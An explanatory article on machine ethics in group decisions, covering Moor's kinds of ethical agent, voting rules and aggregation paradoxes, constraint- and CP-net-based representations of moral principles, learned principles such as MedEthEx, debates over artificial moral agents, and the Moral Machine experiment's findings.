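# Machine ethics in collective decisions

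## What is machine ethics, and why does it matter for collective decisions?

Machine ethics is the study and design of artificial agents that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. An artificial agent is any system that selects its actions with some independence, such as a robot, a driving program, or software that answers medical questions. The older field of computer ethics deals with how people ought to use computers. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by autonomy, since machine ethics concerns whether the machine's own decisions are ethically sound.

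Early technical work mostly considered one machine facing one dilemma. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the previous survey of technical approaches, from 2006, covered only single agents. Yet many of the decisions machines take part in are shared by several parties. For example, hospital staff draw up a rota with scheduling software, and a patient and their family settle a daily routine with a care robot. If the members of such a group disagree about what is right, they need a way to reach one decision from several moral views, even if the machine has good principles.

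### Kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James H. Moor proposed a classification of ethical agents in 2006 that researchers still use. He restated it with everyday examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). His weakest category, the ethical impact agent, includes anything whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. A watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Almost every machine belongs in this category, so researchers are mostly interested in the stronger ones.

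An *implicit* ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is close, and cash machines check the balance and pay out the right sum. Neither contains any statement of why crashing or short-changing people is wrong, because the designers worked that out beforehand.

An *explicit* ethical agent identifies the morally relevant facts in many kinds of situation, applies general principles to them, and works out a resolution when the principles conflict. Moor's example is a system that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. Normal adult humans are the standard example of *full* ethical agents, which can make such judgements and also have the features that philosophers usually ascribe to human moral agents, such as consciousness, free will and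 intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something).

Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and he thought implicit ones were too modest a goal. He answered the objection that ethics requires consciousness by pointing out that a chess program plays chess well without it. He took more seriously the objection that computers lacked the common-sense knowledge on which moral judgement often depends. He also conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. The line between explicit and full agents is sharper, and the roboticist Alan Winfield described it as a "huge gulf" in *How ethical is your ethical robot*.

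In 2007 Moor could call an explicit ethical robot futuristic, but that is harder to maintain now. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman and Coleman, 2025) notes that language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, already advise users and take part in decisions with ethical implications. Moor's definition requires only that an agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had", and a language model arguably meets that. Moor thought the best evidence of a robot's competence would be the quality of the justifications it gave for its decisions. Neuman and Coleman warn that current models can produce detailed and polished accounts of their apparent ethical reasoning, and may describe themselves in socially desirable terms, so a good justification is weaker evidence of good decision-making than it looked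 in 2007. The explicit agent remains a design target, for instance in *ApplE* (2025), a structured vocabulary of applied ethics meant for use by AI systems.

Moor also separates how good a machine's moral judgement is from how much say it should have, a distinction that bears directly on group decisions. Even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose what someone eats for dinner, she might still justifiably want to choose for herself.

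### Three families of moral theory

An explicit agent needs principles, and moral philosophy offers more than one source of them. Suppose a care robot in an old man's flat has access to his medical records, which show bad scan results. His daughter has asked the robot not to tell him until she arrives on Saturday. On Thursday he asks whether the results have come.

*Deontological* ethics, most closely associated with Immanuel Kant, treats morality as a system of duties and rights. Some kinds of act are forbidden no matter what good they might do. If deceiving people is one of them, the robot must not answer "no", even to spare him two days of fear.

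Under *consequentialist* ethics, whose classic authors are Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the agent should do whatever produces the best results overall. The robot would have to weigh the man's two days of dread, alone in the flat, against the time he would gain to prepare himself and the trust he would lose if he later found out. The answer might depend on the man.

*Virtue* ethics, which goes back in the West to Plato and Aristotle, starts from character. It has the robot do what an honest and kind person with good judgement would do. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that honesty does not require tactlessness, but that a person of practical wisdom does not hide a painful truth from someone who really needs to know it, in the belief that hiding it does him good. So the robot should probably tell him, carefully. The same entry cautions against separating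 the families too sharply, since any plausible theory addresses duties, consequences and virtues, and the families differ over which is fundamental.

All three approaches are hard to build. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) judged rules easy to implement but rigid, calculations of consequences complex and prone to error, and virtue opaque, since nobody knows what its training signal should be. They also saw a difficulty common to all three: principles such as "don't lie" are not specified in terms of a machine's outputs. If the robot truthfully replies that the doctor will ring on Saturday, deciding whether it has deceived the man takes a rich understanding of the situation, which Greene and colleagues thought might require something like general intelligence.

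Greene and colleagues describe two ways that even a well-codified set of rules breaks down, which they trace to Aristotle's discussion of law. Sometimes applying a rule strictly gives an unacceptable result, often because obeying it violates another rule. Sometimes the rules don't cover a case because nobody foresaw it. Aristotle's judge therefore needs equity, the capacity to correct or supplement the rules by independent judgement. Greene and colleagues consider how to give a machine this capacity a central question.

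Their tentative suggestion already resembles a collective decision. In their account, human brains produce both a rule-like response and a cost-benefit response to a moral dilemma, and a further process then determines which to follow. Engineers could reproduce that arrangement inside one agent or spread it across several. In a group, some agents would apply simple rules, others would make limited cost-benefit calculations, and a weighting of their verdicts would determine what the group does.

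### How a vote turns preferences into a choice

Weighting verdicts is a form of preference aggregation, which is any procedure that turns the preferences of several parties into one choice or ranking. The best-studied kind is the voting rule, which takes each voter's ranking of the options and returns one or more winners. Different rules can return different winners from the same rankings, as *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) shows with five voters and four options.

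| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a | b | c | d |
| Second | b | b | c | b | b |
| Third | c | c | d | d | c |
| Last | d | d | a | a | a |

Under *plurality*, each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Option *a* wins with two votes, since *b*, *c* and *d* get one each. Under the *Borda count*, each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. Option *a* gets 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 points, while *b* gets 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 and wins (*c* gets 8 and *d* gets 5). The Borda count takes into account that three of the five voters rank *a* last and that all five rank *b* first or second, which plurality ignores.

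The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters in which candidate A wins under plurality, B wins under the Borda count, and C beats every rival in a head-to-head vote. Scholars have argued since the eighteenth century over whether B or C should win such an election, and results in the theory of voting suggest that no single method, including the Borda count, is best in all situations. Anyone who builds a voting rule into a machine therefore takes a side in an unsettled dispute.

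### When the vote breaks everyone's principle

Greene and colleagues start from a worse problem than disagreement between reasonable rules. They argue that aggregating only preferences can produce outcomes that respect no ethical principle or safety constraint, even when every member of the group accepts such a principle and votes in keeping with it.

Suppose a head nurse, a doctor and a scheduling program decide leave requests on a small hospital ward by majority vote. Three nurses, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have each asked for Friday night off, and nobody else can cover. All three voters follow the rule that the ward must always have a nurse, so each approves two requests and refuses one.

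| | Ana off? | Ben off? | Chloe off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nurse | yes | no | yes |
| Doctor | no | yes | yes |
| Scheduling program | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each request passes by two votes to one, and the ward is empty on Friday night, an outcome nobody voted for. The pattern of votes comes from *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014), which presents it as a budget problem in which the voters can afford two projects but approve three.

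Grandi also gives the exact condition under which majority voting on separate yes-or-no issues is safe for an odd number of voters. Majority voting preserves the principle, however the votes fall, if and only if the principle can be written as a list of requirements that each have at most two alternatives, as in "this or that". The ward example shows why. With only two nurses, the principle is "Ana stays or Ben stays". To send both home, one majority must approve Ana's leave and another must approve Ben's. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have voted to empty the ward, against the principle. With three nurses, emptying the ward takes three majorities, which need not have any member in common.

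There are two obvious repairs, but neither fully solves the problem. One is for the decision-makers to rank complete rotas instead of voting request by request. If they all rank the rota that leaves the ward empty last, the Borda count will never select it. But the number of possible rotas doubles with each request, from eight for three requests to more than a million for twenty. Greene and colleagues identify this as one difference between machine settings and ordinary elections. In machine settings, the options can far outnumber the voters, they are built from features that depend on one another, and information about preferences is often missing or imprecise.

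The other fix is to rule out the forbidden outcome and choose among the rest. But the three ballots on the ward are each for a different permissible rota, and the principle provides no way to choose among them.

Greene and colleagues left open whether a group's ethical principles could enter the procedure as the preferences of one more voter, a "dummy" agent, or need separate treatment. In the ward example, a dummy voter seems a poor fit for at least some principles. If it votes against all three leave requests, each vote ties two to two and the result depends on the tie-break. In a group of thirty split in the same proportions, it loses every vote by twenty to eleven. If it had enough weight to win every vote, all leave would be refused, though the principle requires only that *someone* stay. That requirement can't naturally be expressed as separate votes on Ana, Ben and Chloe. It works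 better as a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must meet.

Other values do behave like preferences. A rota can share out free weekends more or less fairly, and a group might give up a little fairness to keep an experienced nurse on a difficult night. Greene and colleagues accept that values often come in degrees, so they doubt that simple constraints will be enough. They propose replacing plain preference aggregation with a procedure that keeps preferences, values and principles distinct and stops preferences from overriding principles.

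They also asked whether individual and collective principles need different models. Arguably, they do. "Do not lie to a nurse about why you refused her leave" binds each decision-maker separately, and each can keep or break it alone. "Never leave the ward empty" applies to the rota as a whole, and the group on the ward broke it although no individual member did.

The 2016 paper states a problem and proposes a research programme, but it presents no working system or experiment. It grew out of a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists a recommended grant of $275,000, with Francesca Rossi as lead investigator. Yu and colleagues say the paper's vision was followed up by a voting system trained on judgements from the Moral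 Machine, an online experiment about accidents with self-driving cars.

### Consensus and compromise

Greene and colleagues expect humans and machines to reach joint decisions through either consensus or compromise. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases everyone accepts the same outcome. Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, distinguishes them by what the parties believe. For example, one party may want policy A and another policy B, and they settle on C. They have reached a consensus if both have become convinced that C is the best solution, and a compromise if they accept C without being convinced of that.

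Suppose the three decision-makers on the ward talk it over and discover that Chloe has had the last four Fridays off. All three now think it right that she should stay, so they have reached a consensus. Suppose instead that they split the night into three shifts, one for each nurse. This is a compromise, because the head nurse still believes Ben should have done the whole night and the doctor believes the same of Ana, but both accept the split. A record showing that all parties accepted the outcome would be the same in both cases.

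A voting rule also does not produce consensus by picking a broadly acceptable winner. In the five-voter election above, *b* wins the Borda count by a wide margin, although only one voter thinks it is the best option. If the other four accept the result, they have compromised, because the count did not change their minds.

In what philosophers call an overlapping consensus, people with fundamentally different moral views endorse the same principles for their own reasons. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* discusses common-ground agreements, which resemble this kind of consensus. But the essay considers the classic compromise, in which every side gains on balance and gives up something it values, more promising in polarised politics.

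People disagree about whether there should be a presumption in favour of compromise. *Must We Compromise* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes the political theorist Christian Rostbøll's argument that to compromise with people is to respect them as fellow rulers, who should have some influence even when they lose the vote. According to the essay, this argument is most convincing for permanent minorities, groups that rarely or never win, but a general push to compromise can reinforce unfairness where the inequalities involved mirror existing disparities.

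## How can a machine represent a moral principle and reason with it?

A machine can join a consensus or compromise only if it has some representation of the principles at stake. Greene and colleagues point out that without one, it could not explain its behaviour to the rest of the group. Computer scientists already had well-studied tools for handling constraints, which restrict what a program may do, and preferences, which rank the options that remain. Greene and colleagues proposed adapting these tools to ethics.

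Consider an old woman who lives alone with a care robot. She has refused her evening tablet, and she has told the robot not to discuss her health with anyone. The robot can do nothing, remind her again in an hour, or ring her nurse.

### Ruling options out

Suppose the robot has two hard constraints: never disclose her medical information without permission, and never ignore a missed dose. Calling the nurse would break the first and doing nothing would break the second, so reminding her is the only option that meets both.

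*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) maps results of this kind onto the categories of deontological ethics. An action is impermissible if it fails any constraint, obligatory if it is the only one that meets them all, and permissible if it is one of several that do. On this reading, the robot has a duty to remind her. If its designers had left out the constraint on missed doses, reminding her and leaving the matter alone would both be permissible, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them. If they kept that constraint and added another because she had forbidden the robot to mention the tablet again, no action would be permissible.

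Loreggia, Rossi and Venable admit that Kant's criteria for sorting actions are very different from lists of forbidden combinations, and they suggest writing separate sets of constraints for specific domains.

### Weighing one value against another

A soft constraint gives each option a level on an ordered scale, and a rule combines the levels from different constraints. A hard constraint is the special case with only two levels, pass and fail. In the weighted version, the levels are penalties, and the robot picks the option with the lowest total.

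Suppose *h* is the danger of missing this tablet. Doing nothing has a penalty of 3*h*. Reminding her has a penalty of *h*, because she may refuse again, plus 1 for pestering her. Calling the nurse removes the danger but has a penalty of 4 for the breach of confidence.

| Tablet | Leave it (3*h*) | Remind her (*h* + 1) | Ring the nurse (4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin, *h* = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 | Leave it |
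| Blood pressure tablet, *h* = 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Remind her |
| Anti-clotting drug, *h* = 5 | 15 | 6 | 4 | Ring the nurse |

The choice changes at *h* = 0.5 and again at *h* = 3. The hard constraints gave the same answer for all three tablets.

The rule for combining costs matters as much as the weights, and choosing it means choosing part of a moral theory. The robot could judge each option by its worst cost instead of its total, which is how "fuzzy" constraints work. At *h* = 3.5, reminding her has the higher total (4.5 against 4), so adding up favours ringing the nurse. But the worst cost of a reminder is 3.5 and that of ringing the nurse is 4, so the fuzzy rule favours the reminder. Loreggia and colleagues associate adding up with utilitarianism, the consequentialist theory that aims at the greatest total of well-being, and the fuzzy rule with the view that one ethical violation spoils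 the whole option.

Weighted goals are similar to soft constraints but simpler. Each goal is a statement that is true or false of an option, such as "nobody outside the flat learns of her illness", and has a numerical weight for how much it matters. The program usually adds up the weights of the goals an option violates, though it can also take the largest weight instead.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives a good argument against relying on weights alone. It describes a hospital robot that serves three patients and has to recharge its battery. One patient needs resuscitating now. The robot has enough power to do it but not to get back to the charging station afterwards, and more emergencies are likely later. Whatever value the designers put on a life, there is a version of this case in which the robot maximises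 expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) by going off to recharge. Baum and colleagues hold that it should treat the patient who needs help now. They add that even ethicists who disagree would probably not want to build a robot that left to recharge, because nobody who saw it turn away from a dying patient would trust it.

They therefore use principles as a filter and choose among the options that pass by utility. The principles are ranked, and the highest-ranked one that applies to the situation determines which options pass. Greene and colleagues had a similar division in mind, with hard constraints for basic ethical "laws" and softer, context-dependent ones for the rest of common-sense morality. If two principles of equal rank conflict, the filter can still reject every option, and Baum and colleagues leave open what the robot should do then.

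### Principles under uncertainty

The filter also requires definite information about which principles apply. The hospital robot has only probabilities for how urgent a call is, because patients who could label their own requests would be tempted to mark every one as urgent.

For such cases Greene and colleagues proposed chance constraints, which put an upper bound, δ, on the probability of breaking a principle:

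P(the action breaks the principle) ≤ δ

Suppose the principle is that the old woman must not come to serious harm, and the risk is 3% if the robot does nothing, 0.8% if it reminds her and 0.1% if it rings the nurse. A hard constraint would forbid all three options because each carries some risk. If the principle instead allows a risk of up to δ, the robot may remind her or ring the nurse when δ is 1%, but may only ring the nurse when δ is 0.5%.

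Somebody has to choose δ, and a bound that seems strict for one decision can be lax over many. If the robot ran a 1% risk every evening, and the evenings were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 97%. Greene and colleagues drew on fields such as space missions, where planners schedule activities to withstand malfunctions. They proposed developing software to enforce such bounds on ethical principles, but did not present any.

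Baum and colleagues suggest a different treatment of uncertainty. Their robot would consider every situation it might be in and construct an argument from each principle that would apply there. It would weight each argument by the probability of the situation and the importance of the principle, then choose the best-supported action. It would also store the arguments so it could later explain the decision to the patients. This is also a proposal that has not been tested in an experiment.

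### Preferences without numbers

A conditional preference network (CP-net) represents preferences without requiring people to say how much worse one act is than another. Few people could say, for example, how many times worse a breach of confidence is than a nagging reminder. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) presents the network as a compact, qualitative way to represent preferences. Each statement in it ranks the values of one feature, and the ranking sometimes depends on other features. Greene and colleagues give the example that on a country road, driving slowly is better than driving fast. This statement holds all else being equal, so it compares only trips that differ only in speed. It does not imply that a slow trip with a drunk driver is better than a fast one with a sober driver.

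Suppose the old woman cares about two features: whether the robot keeps the matter private or tells the nurse, and whether it stays quiet or reminds her. She prefers privacy to telling the nurse and quiet to reminders, regardless of the other feature. One option beats another if changing one feature at a time, always for the worse, leads from the first option to the second. Her best option is therefore that the robot keeps the matter private and stays quiet, and her worst is that it tells the nurse and reminds her. Her stated preferences do not rank the two options in between against each other, because each is better on one feature and worse on the other.

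*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) uses CP-nets to represent moral judgements because they are graphical and intuitive. They also suit moral theories that rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another. But Loreggia and colleagues note two drawbacks. The first is that CP-nets cannot express some rankings. The second is that comparing two given options can take a very long time, although the best option overall is quick to find as long as the features do not depend on one another in a circle. This delay could be unacceptable when a machine has only seconds to choose between two disasters.

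Conditional preferences can fix the vote on the hospital ward, where three separate majorities gave every nurse the night off. Suppose the group votes on Ana, then Ben, then Chloe, and each voter's CP-net includes the statement "if Ana and Ben are both off, Chloe should stay". Ana and Ben get their leave by two votes to one, as before, but all three voters then keep Chloe on. However, the order of voting decides who stays. If the group had started with Chloe and finished with Ana, Ana would have worked the night.

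In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) study this procedure, known as sequential voting, for features with two values. They prove that its winner would also win the imaginary election most similar to the real one in which all voters have the same CP-net. In a mathematical sense, the vote finds the nearest consensus without changing any voter's preferences.

### When may the agent follow its own preferences?

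Finding the "nearest" election requires a measure of the distance between two CP-nets. A machine can use the same measure to detect when a preference is too far from an ethical principle. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a procedure that uses two CP-nets, one for the preferences of the agent or its user and one for the ethical priorities. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the agent may follow the preferences. Otherwise, it moves down the preference ordering until it reaches an option within a second threshold of the ethical priorities.

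The exact measure compares the two CP-nets on every pair of options. A pair adds 0 if the CP-nets treat it alike, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one of them ranks it. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks gives a result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the ethical CP-net also prefers privacy. But as long as the matter stays private, it ranks reminding above staying quiet, and once the nurse knows, it ranks staying quiet above reminding. This puts all four options in order:

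1. private, reminded
2. private, quiet
3. nurse told, quiet
4. nurse told, reminded

The woman's CP-net reverses one of the six pairs, the top two options, which adds 1. It does not rank "private, reminded" against "nurse told, quiet", which adds 0.5. The other four pairs match, so the distance is 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. The robot may therefore do as she prefers and say nothing if the first threshold is 0.3, but not if it is 0.2. In the latter case, if the second threshold allows only the best ethical option, the robot reminds her and keeps the matter private.

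The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Nine two-valued features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs, and Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two CP-nets of that size. They devised two approximations that compare the statements instead of the options and take about 27 milliseconds. Because they lacked real data, they generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each number of features from two to nine, and tested whether each approximation correctly identified which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. One approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the other about 13%.

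Errors of this size can matter near a threshold. For the old woman, the more accurate approximation gives 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. A robot with a threshold of 0.2 would be allowed to stay quiet under this approximation but not under the exact measure.

The distance also counts every pair of options equally, which is a deeper problem. The woman's CP-net and the ethical one differ in only one conditional statement, but that statement determines which option is best. The distance can therefore be low even when the two CP-nets seriously conflict over the decision the agent is about to make, so the method is poorly suited to outright prohibitions.

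*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports an experiment on the procedure in which conforming to the ethical priorities did not significantly worsen decisions, as measured by the user's own preferences. This suggests that users would lose little by conforming, but it is not evidence that the ethical CP-net was right.

### Learning a principle from clear cases

In all these methods, somebody has to write down the weights or the conditional statements. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson instead use a program to infer the principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They start from W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties, obligations that a person should try to satisfy but that a stronger one can override. Ross listed seven, including duties not to harm others and to keep promises. His theory lacks a procedure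 for deciding which duty takes priority when two conflict, and the Andersons try to have the program learn one.

In 2006 Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested the idea with a program called MedEthEx. It deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker has to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The program describes each action by how far it satisfies or violates each duty, which gives 18 possible combinations.

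The learning step uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Roughly, the program starts with a rule that covers too much, such as "always try again". It adds conditions until the rule no longer covers any case in which the ethicists would accept the refusal. If that leaves out some cases in which they would try again, it adds an alternative set of conditions that covers them. MedEthEx needed only four training cases to find a rule that covered the other fourteen. Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit to the patient.

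The rule supports trying again if the old woman refuses her anti-clotting drug while confused by a fever. If she understands the danger and refuses anyway, it supports accepting her decision, however great the danger. But with the weighted costs, a large enough *h* always made the robot do something about the missed dose.

Four cases were enough because people had already picked the three duties and scored every action on them, so the program had only a small space to search. Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, extended the approach to other domains with a program that identifies the relevant features and duties through a dialogue with ethicists. Ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 test questions, or about 88%. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later used a learned principle to control a care robot, first in simulation and then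 in a physical machine.

Other methods learn from examples without producing a rule that anyone can read. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples of suitable and unsuitable films, and separately from the child's ratings. The designer sets how far the parent's examples override the ratings. By 2026 researchers were also inferring from people's choices how much weight they give to different values, and evaluating agents built this way in simulated settings. With these methods, people don't have to state their principles. Loreggia and colleagues worry that any agent that learns its ethics may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and may pick up the biases of its training data.

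### Recognising a lie

All the calculations above used facts that were already labelled. Suppose the robot rings the nurse and says only, "Could you look in tonight?" It has not mentioned the tablet, but the nurse will probably guess. No constraint solver can work out whether that counts as a disclosure, so the formal tools do not resolve Greene and colleagues' difficulty about "don't lie".

Language models can now suggest labels from an ordinary description of a situation, so this step looks more feasible than it did in 2016. But a guarantee that relies on labels holds only if the labels are correct. If the model misses one disclosure in fifty, the robot will break its "hard" constraint in those cases, however rigorous the solver. The constraint is then in effect a chance constraint, and nobody has set a limit on how likely a violation may be.

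A similar problem affects the list of options. Greene and colleagues observe that a consequentialist machine would have to represent all the actions open to it. The care robot had three options, but a human carer would probably also have thought of asking the woman why she doesn't want the tablet.

### When the rules give a bad answer, or none

The tools differ in how they handle the two failures that Aristotle's judge needs equity to correct. The hard constraints produced a bad result for the anti-clotting drug because they allowed only a reminder when the danger was greatest. The weights avoided this only because the designer had foreseen that some tablets matter more than others.

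Suppose the pharmacy has recalled the tablets as contaminated, and no feature in the robot's program covers recalls. The hard constraints still require the robot to remind her, and the weighted method still selects the option with the lowest total, with no sign in either calculation that something is wrong.

Some gaps are easier to detect. If no option satisfies a set of hard constraints, or a CP-net leaves the leading options unranked, the robot can ask a person. Weighted costs almost always give an answer, so they are more flexible than hard constraints but also more likely to hide a gap.

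The Andersons' method partly solves this problem, since ethicists can add the new case and have the program learn a revised principle, but the revision helps only later patients. None of these systems corrects the rule in the case at hand, which is what Aristotle's judge does.

### Should anyone build such agents?

In 2018, the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins disputed six reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents: that such agents are inevitable, prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better about morality than people do, and help people understand human morality.

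Eight researchers answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), each speaking for themselves or with a co-author. Much of the dispute over whether artificial moral agents are inevitable depends on van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that alerts a person to the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. Corti is used in life-and-death situations, but the person makes the decision.

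The respondents disagree among themselves. Adam Poulsen rejects the argument from inevitability, but thinks a shortage of carers will make moral agents necessary in healthcare. He would give them only limited moral freedom, and would give a surgical robot none, because an ethical decision during an operation might injure the patient. Ben Byford replies that people often can't react fast enough to make the decision themselves, for example in a self-driving car. Alan Winfield values the research as a way to study moral behaviour, but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

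Fabio Fossa's reply is the most relevant to the care robot. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, giving the task to an autonomous machine also gives the machine a moral role. This seems right for the missed tablet, because even a robot that always gives a reminder, or never does, follows somebody's answer to a moral question. But it doesn't follow that the robot should reason about the question itself. Its designers could settle the answer in advance, which would make it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, like the cash machine.

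The Andersons think autonomous machines will inevitably do things of ethical significance, so somebody will need to work out how those machines should behave. They deny having claimed that machines must take over every moral role, and they recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. They also want a machine's designers and builders to take the blame for its unethical behaviour.

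How much this leaves for machines to decide depends on how often ethicists agree. The 2018 article *GenEth* argues optimistically that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat them than about how they should treat one another. That is plausible for a robot alone with one patient, but in a group, the machine's decision often determines how people treat one another. A scheduling program built on the Andersons' plan could rule out leaving the hospital ward empty, but it would have to let the staff decide whether Ana, Ben or Chloe works on Friday night.

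## What did the Moral Machine experiment measure, and what did it find?

The Andersons' programs learned their principles from ethicists, whereas the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016, let any visitor decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made on the site by December 2017.

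Awad and colleagues wanted the public's view because agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected their solution and refused to use self-driving cars. Researchers have since trained a voting system on the data and given the same dilemmas to language models, so any flaw in the original measurement could affect later work.

### How the dilemmas worked

In every dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and two groups of one to five characters are in danger. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group and spares the other. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy riding in the car. The visitor sees the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of the two outcomes.

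The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare the characters.

A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one that was entirely random. The software matched the two groups closely. For example, a gender dilemma set a male athlete against a female athlete, and an age dilemma set a girl against a woman or an elderly woman, but never a man. In a dilemma about numbers, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one, plus extras. The software varied the three situational factors at random in every dilemma, which gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

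Most surveys can test only a few such factors at once, because each added factor greatly increases the number of respondents needed. The site's huge audience let the researchers test all nine at once.

### From clicks to an average effect

Awad and colleagues measured each factor's influence by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability that people spare a group when one feature of the group changes and the others vary at random.

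Suppose visitors judge three equally common versions of a dilemma between a girl and an old woman.

| Where the girl is | Where the old woman is | Visitors who spare the girl | Visitors who spare the old woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | On the crossing | 70% | 30% |
| On the crossing | In the car | 80% | 20% |
| On the crossing | On the crossing | 75% | 25% |
| Average | | 75% | 25% |

The AMCE of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same clicks also give the AMCE of being a pedestrian, though only the first two rows set a pedestrian against a passenger. In those rows, visitors spare the pedestrian 30% and 80% of the time, an average of 55%, and the passenger 70% and 20% of the time, an average of 45%, so the AMCE is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The girl is the pedestrian in one row and the passenger in the other, so the preference for the young cancels out.

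Visitors had to spare exactly one of the two groups, so an AMCE of *d* means that they spared the favoured group with probability (1 + *d*) ÷ 2.

### What people chose

Visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, a difference in probability of 0.49. In some of these dilemmas, the younger group consisted of adults and the older group of elderly people.

The other two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. The next strongest were for sparing people who crossed legally and people of higher status, which in this analysis meant executives rather than homeless people. The preferences for sparing fit people, women and pedestrians were weaker. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or 53% of choices against 47%.

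Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters, using random dilemmas in which one side had a single character. Visitors were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman. Visitors spared cats least often, followed by criminals, whom they spared less often than dogs.

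These results were stable in several checks. The effects were similar whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth in a session, and whether an outcome appeared on the left or right of the screen. They were somewhat larger among visitors who clicked to read a description of the characters, so unclear pictures probably had not exaggerated the effects.

The effects are harder to compare with one another, because the size of an AMCE depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers chose to ask about. Age does not necessarily matter eight times as much as whether the car swerves, even though its AMCE is about eight times as large (0.49 against 0.06). The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, and left them out of the main results. They estimated that giving these dilemmas equal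 weight would halve the effects of age (to about 0.25), gender, fitness, status and species, and increase the effects of the three situational factors.

### Differences between individuals

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves, and Awad and colleagues analysed 492,921 people's answers. They used one statistical model, a regression, to separate the influence of age, education, gender, income, political views and religious views. None of the six shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Gender and religiosity had the most notable influence.

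Such a shift could change which option the majority chooses when people are split 53% to 47%, but it hardly matters when they are split 75% to 25%.

They also looked for groups with the opposite preferences and found none. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, but women did so more strongly. They made the same comparison between the most and least religious quarters of respondents, the oldest and youngest quarters, and so on for the other characteristics. They concluded that individual variation was theoretically important but not essential information for policymakers. However, they split respondents by one characteristic at a time, so a group defined by several, such as older religious women on low incomes, could still have preferred something different.

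### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They standardised each AMCE to show how far a country was above or below the average of all 130. A clustering program then treated each country's nine values as its position in a nine-dimensional space. It started with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the most similar clusters until it had built a tree containing all the countries.

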